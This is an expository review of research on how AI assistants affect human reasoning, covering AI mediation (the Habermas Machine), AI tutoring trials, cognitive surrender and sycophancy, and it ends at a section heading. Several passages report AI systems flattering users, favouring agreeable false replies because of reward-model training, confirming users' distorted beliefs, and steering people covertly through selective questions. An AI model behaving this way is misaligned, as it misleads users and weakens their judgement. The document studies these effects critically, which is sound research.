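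A devil's advocate argues against whatever a person or group is inclined to believe. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) explains that people often do this badly because they struggle to argue for something they don't believe, and that constant opposition strains relationships. An AI can take on the role without either problem. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added an AI devil's advocate to groups that were predicting risks with the help of another AI system. They found signs that groups were better at judging when to rely on that system's recommendation if the devil's advocate argued against it.

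Too much disagreement among AI advisers can be unhelpful. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made more accurate decisions with advice from three AIs than from one, but five were no better than three. When the AIs all agreed, people felt pressure to conform and relied on them too much. A dissenting minority reduced this pressure, but a sharp split left people confused, less accurate and less confident. A designer might want one dissenter on a panel. If that dissenter always argues against the majority, the designer should tell users. Otherwise, they will take its objection as evidence that the question is open.

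Debate between AIs gives each side a reason to supply what the other leaves out, such as the seven unfavourable facts out of ten in the earlier example. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people who judged a question after an AI debate with people who heard a single AI adviser or deliberated in small groups. It reports that people corrected their judgements through debate.

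These experiments measure decisions that people make with the AI's help or just after it, except for the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, in which unaided accuracy fell, particularly on fabricated news. But the chatbot in that study mostly told people what to conclude, and Rani and colleagues suggest that confident, ready-made answers may discourage people from thinking for themselves. A fair test of coaching would compare that chatbot with one that asks questions and with no chatbot, then give everyone an unannounced problem like the racing case some weeks later. Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence for lasting gains comes from training without AI. That evidence suggests that an AI coach should provide practice on varied problems with immediate feedback, which a language model could do far more cheaply than a semester of teaching.

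### Assistants that warn people in real time

Other proposals would keep the AI present all the time. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several such tools. "Guardian angels" would run in the background and warn people who are about to do something they might regret. "Reflection scaffolding" would act as a Socratic coach in difficult situations. "Rhetoric highlighting" would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. Forethought calls these early sketches and hopes that others will build them.

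Parts of these tools exist. Critical Inker does some of what a Socratic coach would do, though only for writing. Twitter tested something close to a guardian angel by asking users to reconsider replies that its software had classed as offensive. Matthew Katsaros and colleagues reported in 2022 that users cancelled 9 per cent of these replies and revised 22 per cent, and that people who saw the prompts posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets overall.

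A general guardian angel would have a harder task, because regret is rare and differs between people. Suppose someone sends 1,000 messages and would regret 20 of them. An assistant that flags 90 per cent of those 20, and only 5 per cent of the rest, will flag 18 + 49 = 67 messages. Only 27 per cent of its warnings will be justified because, as with the kidney tests, most positives are false when the problem is rare. Users might soon ignore the warnings, or hold back messages they would have been glad to send. The assistant could at least explain why it flagged a message and let the user decide.

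The closest method to rhetoric highlighting that has been tested rewrites slanted language instead of marking it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two experiments in which language models rewrote slanted news. Rewriting headlines did not make them seem more trustworthy to readers with opposing politics. More thorough rewriting did make those readers more open to an article's perspective, without putting off readers who already agreed. The changes worked less well than the models predicted. Readers who see only the rewritten version never learn that the original was slanted, so this method can't teach them to recognise loaded language. Highlighting could, if it explains what is wrong with each sentence. It would also need to apply the same standard to both sides, since marking only one side's exaggerations would mislead readers even if each mark were accurate.

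Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect future assistants to anticipate what users need and to help with broad aims such as "I want to be smarter". But a system that always flags suspicious sentences may help only while it is on, without improving the user's own judgment. That is fine for someone who wants to send fewer embarrassing messages, but someone who wants to become a better judge of rhetoric would do better with a tool that has them pick out suspicious sentences before it shows its own choices, and that does this less often as they improve.

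### Whether questions can steer people covertly

Questions can steer users, even though they seem more respectful than assertions because the user does the reasoning. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked them to estimate the cars' speed. People who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other gave an average estimate of just over 40 miles an hour, while those asked about cars that "hit" each other gave an average of 34. People mistook a suggestion in the wording for their own judgement.

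An AI could do this without stating anything false, because a question claims nothing outright. A truth constraint would therefore not prevent it. In the example with ten facts, a chatbot that asked only about the three favourable ones could mislead someone as much as a one-sided argument would. The user might also be less suspicious, because the conclusion would feel like their own discovery. Susser and his co-authors would call this hidden influence, and Klenk would call it manipulation if the chatbot picked its questions only because they worked.

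Even a neutral question can signal what the questioner thinks. The simulated learner in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* is so anxious that a sceptical tone makes her give up correct ideas. If an assistant asks "Are you sure?" only when it disagrees, users will learn to hear the question as "You're wrong".

Bishop and colleagues used a technique similar to one used in sales. Students first committed, often publicly, to a rule in a case where it was obvious. When they later broke it in a harder case, the teacher gently reminded them of that commitment, and they admitted the mistake with some embarrassment. Among thousands of students, none had ever publicly refused to commit to a rule. The same method could lead people step by step to a conclusion they would have rejected at the outset. It is defensible in the course because the rules are sound, the students know what the course is for, and they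 can argue that the hard case is different. A chatbot that used a series of small agreements to lead a user to a conclusion it kept hidden would lack the last two safeguards.

A developer can test for steering by changing the facts. If 30 per cent of patients like the woman had kidney damage, the first four questions about her test would lead her to

2,970 / (2,970 + 350) = 89 per cent

instead of 17. They are fair questions because the answer depends on the evidence. Questions designed to calm her down would lead to the same reassuring conclusion in both cases. Developers could also draw questions from a published list, such as the one that *Questions* (2025) proposes for a "reflection machine" to put to decision-makers, so that outsiders could look for slanted wording. And when a user asks what the assistant itself thinks, it should say so, because after that point another question would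 only hide its view.

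## The Habermas Machine: AI mediation in group deliberation

The members of a committee or a citizens' assembly may each reason well and still deliberate badly together. Some talk too much, others keep quiet, and open discussion gets harder as the group grows. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether an AI mediator could help. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Like some human mediators, it deals with each person privately and then proposes a statement that everyone might accept.

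### How the machine chooses a statement

A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second model, the reward model, uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
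4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats this to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Members privately criticise that statement. The machine uses their criticisms to write revised versions, which they also rank.
7. Members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

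To see how the ranking step works, suppose that Ann wants to lower the voting age, Ben doesn't, and Cara would start with local elections. The reward model predicts these rankings of three candidates:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lower it now | Local elections first | Keep it at 18 |
| Ben | Keep it at 18 | Local elections first | Lower it now |
| Cara | Local elections first | Lower it now | Keep it at 18 |

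Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs instead. "Local elections first" beats "Lower it now" by two votes to one, because Ben and Cara prefer it. It also beats "Keep it at 18" by two to one, because Ann and Cara prefer it, so it wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because the majorities form a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method in effect discards the narrowest majority.

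*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's endorsement of the statements.

### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, after some training, and was promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no more likely to include the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

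In the main experiments, the researchers also measured agreement within each group, as the percentage of members on the larger side of the question minus the percentage on the smaller. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one, so one person joining the larger side adds 40 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in every fifth discussion. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

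Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups, whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Those groups also had no round of criticism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the statements. But in another experiment without a round of criticism, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The convergence may therefore come from mediation in general, which the machine can provide in seconds.

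To see whether the machine ignored minorities, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement. That weight rose to 36 per cent after the round of criticism. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often, with the majority growing in about 30 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

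The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. In three weekly sessions, they discussed nine questions in small groups, and agreement rose as before. On five questions, opinion across the groups shifted in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move. Groups whose statements leaned further towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way, which is some evidence that any political bias in the machine did not cause these shifts. But the assembly had no unmediated groups for comparison, and it left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include.

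### Rephrasing arguments about gun control

An AI can also help people disagree more constructively without proposing a common position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them argue in an online chat. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3 that periodically suggested three ways to rephrase a message before sending it. One restated the other person's point, another acknowledged their view without agreeing, and the third was more polite. Senders could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they accepted about two thirds of them.

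The experiment had 1,574 participants. Among pairs who received at least one suggestion, the assisted person's partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. The partner was also more willing to respect political opponents' views, by 2.5 points, or about 6 points in conversations long enough for four suggestions. The people who used the assistant also became more respectful of opponents, but did not rate the conversation more highly. Attitudes to gun laws changed no more than in ordinary conversations. Argyle and colleagues found no remaining effects nearly three months later.

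They take the lack of change in policy views as reassurance that the assistant did not manipulate anyone. It does show that the assistant didn't push people towards a side. But a partner who doesn't know about the assistant may take "I can see you care a lot about this issue" as a sign that the sender listened carefully, when the sender may only have clicked on a suggested message. On Noggle's account, that would be trickery if the sender hadn't listened. Telling both people about the assistant would largely solve this problem, though it might also reduce the benefit.

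Message suggestions may also affect whom people choose to talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), 711 people joined group chats and could switch groups between rounds. As the title indicates, AI assistance could make them less likely to separate by opinion.

### Winning endorsement with vague or flattering words

The Habermas Machine is more open than the rephrasing assistant. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they could criticise them and vote. In surveys afterwards, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The machine is therefore not manipulative according to accounts of manipulation that require hidden influence or pressure.

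Klenk's account is harder to satisfy, because the machine selects statements for how much people will endorse them, whether or not the statements reveal reasons. The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive in the political experiments worked similarly. The Habermas Machine is slightly less careless, since participants also rated the quality of each statement's argument regardless of whether they agreed with it, and the researchers used these ratings as a secondary goal in training its reward model.

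Even so, a statement can win by being vague. Suppose the machine adds a fourth candidate to the voting-age example: "Young people deserve a voice, and any change should be fair." Ann, Ben and Cara all rank it second, behind their own favourites. It then beats each of the other three by two votes to one, even though it doesn't specify a voting age.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that selecting statements only for agreement may favour bland ones over proposals concrete enough for a peace agreement. *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, therefore scores the quality of a statement separately from its popularity. Its example of a statement that may be popular but poor is "the wage should be fair".

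In the 2024 experiments, outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, so vagueness doesn't seem to explain its success in small groups. The designers accept that vagueness could become a problem in large groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the results in two further stages. People could check the statements at every stage, but each stage would again favor widely endorsed statements, so the final one might still be bland.

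Flattery is a related risk because people may prefer a mediator who affirms them. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI that prepared people for a negotiation included affirming remarks in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for human mediators. People who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. The researchers suspected that so much affirmation had entrenched people's positions and rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more.

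A mediator can also steer a group without anyone intending it to. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities, with or without an AI facilitator in the chat. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But one version lowered the share that went to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, apparently because facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although they didn't take turns more equally with one. If people can't detect this kind of steering, their satisfaction is poor evidence that it hasn't happened.

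### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to deliberate for themselves, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. The Habermas Machine does little for these relationships because its participants never talk to each other. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes going further by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but they would be unlikely to get better at deliberating without taking part.

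The designers reply that people can find common ground without sharing a belief, by accepting points for the sake of discussion or by setting out clearly where they disagree. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject. This is a good defence of the statements, but it fits the experiments less well, because convergence in members' own opinions was also a measure of success.

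Convergence makes beliefs more accurate only if people converge on the truth. Suppose five people independently judge a factual question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right 68 per cent of the time, so moving towards its view is usually an improvement. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, perhaps because they have all read the same misleading story, the majority will be right 32 per cent of the time. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so it can't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't give participants any information, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

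Other researchers have tested AI facilitators on questions with a correct answer. They used "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member has different information and the group can identify the best option only by pooling it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups choose a host city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions.

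Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), which studied 138 groups of three people choosing the best of three job candidates. Their AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. It didn't know which candidate was best, so it couldn't simply lead people to the answer. With the AI, 56.5 per cent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 per cent without it.

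However, Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a third member joining two who were already right. In half of the groups with AI, the AI messaged each member privately. These groups did not share significantly more of the information about the best candidate that only one member had, yet they did as well as groups where the AI addressed everyone. Counting correct individual votes would show how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

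### Measuring understanding directly

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, measured the quality of discussion without treating agreement as the goal. In the study, 391 groups of three discussed a policy. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. Scores reflected qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, while answering the questions in writing brought no detectable improvement.

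The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Over the whole session, people who had used the chatbot changed their opinions no more than the others did, which suggests that it didn't steer them. One weakness is that the same language model both acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so people may have picked up a style that it rates highly. Li and colleagues compared some of its scores with those of another model and of human raters, and found good agreement.

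Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also said they understood their opponents' reasons better, but this advantage was no longer significant afterwards. They were only reporting their own impression, as were the Habermas Machine's participants when they said they had learned about other viewpoints. A stricter test would ask each person to write the best case for the other side and have people on that side judge whether it was fair.

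Knowledge is just as easy to test. Researchers could give each member of a Habermas Machine group a few accurate facts that the others lack, then check whether those facts reach the final statement and whether members can recall them a month later. Independent judges could also list the policies that the statement rules out, since a vague statement would rule out few. The comparison groups should spend the same amount of time reading and criticising one another's opinions without a mediator. If the mediated groups agreed more but didn't know more or describe their opponents' views better, the machine would be a good way to draft compromises but would not have improved anyone's reasoning.

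## Help that leaves people reasoning worse

An AI system can leave people worse at reasoning without deceiving or pressuring them. If it gives them correct answers, they can skip the practice that would have taught them to find those answers. If it agrees with them too readily, they may grow surer of opinions they have never tested. A developer could build either kind of system with good intentions, and users might well be pleased with it.

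### A mathematics trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, but its instructions included the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints and withhold the answer.

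The table gives average scores as a percentage of full marks, calculated from the estimates in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful.

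The students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

Bastani and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Practice scores suggest a lot of copying. Compared with students without AI, those using GPT Base scored an estimated 36 points higher on problems it always got right and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Another possible explanation is that GPT Base taught students mistakes, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time. But its errors of reasoning on a practice problem did not significantly lower scores on the matching exam problem.

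Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the trial can't show which difference prevented the harm. More accurate answers alone would probably not have prevented it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults fraction problems and let some of the adults use GPT-5, whose instructions included the correct solution to every problem. They then removed the AI without warning and had everyone try three more problems alone.

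In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these problems, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. The AI had helped weak participants reach three, so this rule removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test beforehand. Among the 585 who remained, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent.

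Most of that loss came from the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. These groups had done equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so some may also have stopped trying because they were annoyed to lose the tool.

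### Where AI help improves learning

Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and the other could use none. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the AI group answered 63 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the other group. About three quarters of this advantage remained a week later, when the AI group also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without help.

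This seems to contradict the Turkish trial only because the students needed different things. In Turkey, a teacher had already explained the topic, and the chatbot did the practice that should have come next. The undergraduates knew little about their subject and most often asked the AI to explain it. They spent 12 per cent less of their time on writing than the other group and 10 per cent more on reading and searching. Students who had the AI write for them produced better essays on the day, but this advantage was gone a week later.

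Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, about as much as GPT Base lowered them. Scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 when students practised in class with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance, and by 0.34 when they used an AI tutor based on the course textbook.

The gains tend to come from systems that make students do the work themselves, like the question-based coaching described earlier. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a trial of mathematics practice, found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get their next attempt right. The evidence that they remembered more later was weaker, though it was most encouraging when the AI was part of a programme that aimed for three correct answers in a row.

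### When it is reasonable to let AI do the thinking

Handing a mental task to a tool, known as cognitive offloading, is often sensible. A nurse who works out a dose on a calculator gets less practice at arithmetic but makes fewer mistakes. Offloading does more harm when the task was meant to build a skill, or when the person needs that skill to notice the tool's errors. For example, a nurse who doesn't know what a normal dose looks like will not catch a misplaced decimal point.

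In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading, in which people keep thinking and use the tool to help, from what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the tool's answer without checking it. They gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

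Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong answers it gave them.

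Even so, these people did not lose by having the AI. If it was wrong half the time, they solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than people who worked alone. If they had relied on it in the same way whatever its accuracy, they would have broken even with an AI that was right only

(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 36 per cent

of the time. The damage was to their calibration. Confidence averaged 65 per cent without AI and 77 per cent with it, so people were overconfident by about 20 points alone and by 26 with the AI. Paying for correct answers and telling people after each puzzle whether they had been right raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Most AI users outside a laboratory get no such feedback.

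Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a larger effect on confidence in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model they used nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, while people who could consult it declined only 6 per cent of the time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Small rewards and penalties made people more careful, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

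The participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and trusting a chatbot about films may be reasonable given how it usually performs. It is harder to excuse being 76 per cent confident about the colour of a uniform based on a source one has not checked.

Philosophers disagree about how far to trust a source that knows more than we do. On one view, its judgement should replace our own reasons. Suppose an AI is right about a kind of question 90 per cent of the time and its user 60 per cent. The user who always follows it will be right 90 per cent of the time. One who overrules it on a fifth of questions, chosen by mood, will be right only

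0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent

of the time. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, objects that people who stop using their own reasons lose their expertise and can't tell when the AI has failed, especially if it never hesitates. He proposes treating its output as one strong reason among others. By default, people should defer to an AI with a proven record, but they should hold back or reconsider if

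- the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees; or
- they have relevant evidence that it probably didn't consider.

The woman who stopped taking her blood-pressure tablet should probably believe an assistant that reports what large trials found. But if she also takes a strong painkiller every day and hasn't mentioned it, the assistant's reassurance about her kidneys may not apply to her. She needs to know enough to realise the painkiller matters, which is one reason for people to keep some understanding of a subject even when the AI knows more.

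In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models continue patterns in text without forming beliefs about the world, and that fluent answers give users a feeling of knowing without having judged anything. The first point is not decisive, because people rightly trust thermometers, which have no beliefs either. The second is more worrying, because a single polished answer hides any disagreement between sources, while a search engine at least shows several of them.

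### Why assistants agree too much

People who defer to an assistant depend on it to tell them when they are wrong. A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, is less likely to do so. If the woman says her tablets are ruining her kidneys, such an assistant might praise her for listening to her body.

Part of the cause is how developers train assistants. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train the assistant to write replies that score highly with a reward model based on those comparisons. Suppose that raters prefer a reply that agrees with them to an equally accurate one that doesn't 60 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. Because errors are hard to spot, they prefer a true reply to an equally agreeable false one only 55 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1.22 to 1. If the two preferences are independent, a false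 reply that agrees will beat a true reply that disagrees at odds of

1.5 / 1.22 = 1.23 to 1,

or 55 per cent of the time. The reward model will therefore score the false reply slightly higher, and an assistant trained to maximise that score may give the false reply nearly every time.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar preference in real ratings that developers use for this kind of training. Whether a reply matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check.

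### More certain and less willing to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The forum's members may have misjudged some of these disputes, but probably not half of them.

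In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. One reason may be that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often. The experiment had no group that thought about the conflict without AI, so some of the difference may have come from the non-sycophantic model talking people out of their position.

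Cheng and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that participants in this experiment, and in a similar one with imaginary conflicts, rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one was highly biased. When the researchers separated validation from one-sided selection of facts, they found that validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while the one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain.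 An assistant that stopped complimenting users could therefore still cause most of this harm by selecting facts that support what they already believe.

### Patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to check about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for three ways a conversation could weaken someone's judgement.

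| Pattern | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's theory that colleagues are plotting against them | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and the user adopts the verdict | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a message ending a relationship and the user sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

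Milder versions were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 10 million conversations a day would still produce over 7,000 of the first kind. They were most frequent in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and the overall rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether it rose because the models, the users or the uses had changed.

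These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers usually couldn't see what people did next, and a user who asks for a draft and sends it unchanged may have done so because they liked it. Users also usually took an active part. Many asked directly what to do or whether they were right, and accepted the reply with little resistance.

Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than others. But ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgement or sent a message it had written, and some users wrote that they should have trusted their own instincts. People who appeared to have acted on a false belief still rated the conversation highly.

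### Whether sycophancy is manipulation

Giving students an answer they asked for is not manipulation on most accounts, even if it leaves them less able to solve the next problem. Sycophancy is harder to classify. On Noggle's account, flattery is trickery if it is meant to give people too high an opinion of themselves or their views, but an assistant trained on ratings may have no such purpose. Klenk's account fits better because it can apply without intent. Training selects agreeable replies because people like them, whether or not the replies reveal any reasons. The influence is also hidden in practice, since Rathje's participants thought the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased.

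One argument against calling sycophancy manipulation is that manipulators normally steer people somewhere, while a sycophant follows wherever the user is already going. A friend who agrees with everything you say is a poor adviser but hardly a manipulator. This defence is weaker for a company that profits when people come back. The accusation of manipulation seems fairest against a developer who knows that user ratings reward flattery and keeps training on them unchanged. Even if sycophancy isn't manipulation, users could reasonably complain that they asked for an opinion and the AI just repeated theirs.

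### Fixes, and what users think of them

The simplest fix is to instruct the model differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 81.9 per cent with these instructions, 59.6 per cent without them, and 8.7 per cent when it was told to agree as much as possible.

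People liked the more accurate assistant less. In one study, about 200 people discussed policies with one of four versions of the model, and in another, 198 people got its comments on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was instructed to be respectful, and they trusted it less than the ordinary model. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users 72 per cent of the time on one standard test. People who used the accurate version wrote no better emails and changed their opinions about as often as the others, though they were more likely than users of the ordinary model to become less confident. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a moderate benefit.

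Developers can also change how they train models. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave models extra training on simple examples in which the truth of a claim had nothing to do with the user's stated opinion. This made the models less likely to echo users' opinions on new questions.

Changing an assistant's tone appears to do little to reduce the harm from sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found that sycophancy distorted people's judgement equally in both. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no difference either. An assistant can therefore probably stay friendly, as long as it also says when the user seems to be wrong. For example, it can sympathise with someone who has quarrelled with their sister and still ask how she might describe the quarrel.

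The harder problem is that developers learn what to build partly from what users like. Students saw no harm in the chatbot that lowered their exam scores, and people in conflicts preferred the model that made them less willing to apologise. Developers could instead measure how well people do later without the AI, as the mathematics trial did, or ask people to rate advice after seeing its results. The Claude conversations suggest that later ratings would catch some bad advice about what to do or say. They would be less useful for catching false beliefs, because a person who still holds one has no reason to lower the rating.

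## Rules against manipulation in the EU AI Act and in developers' specifications

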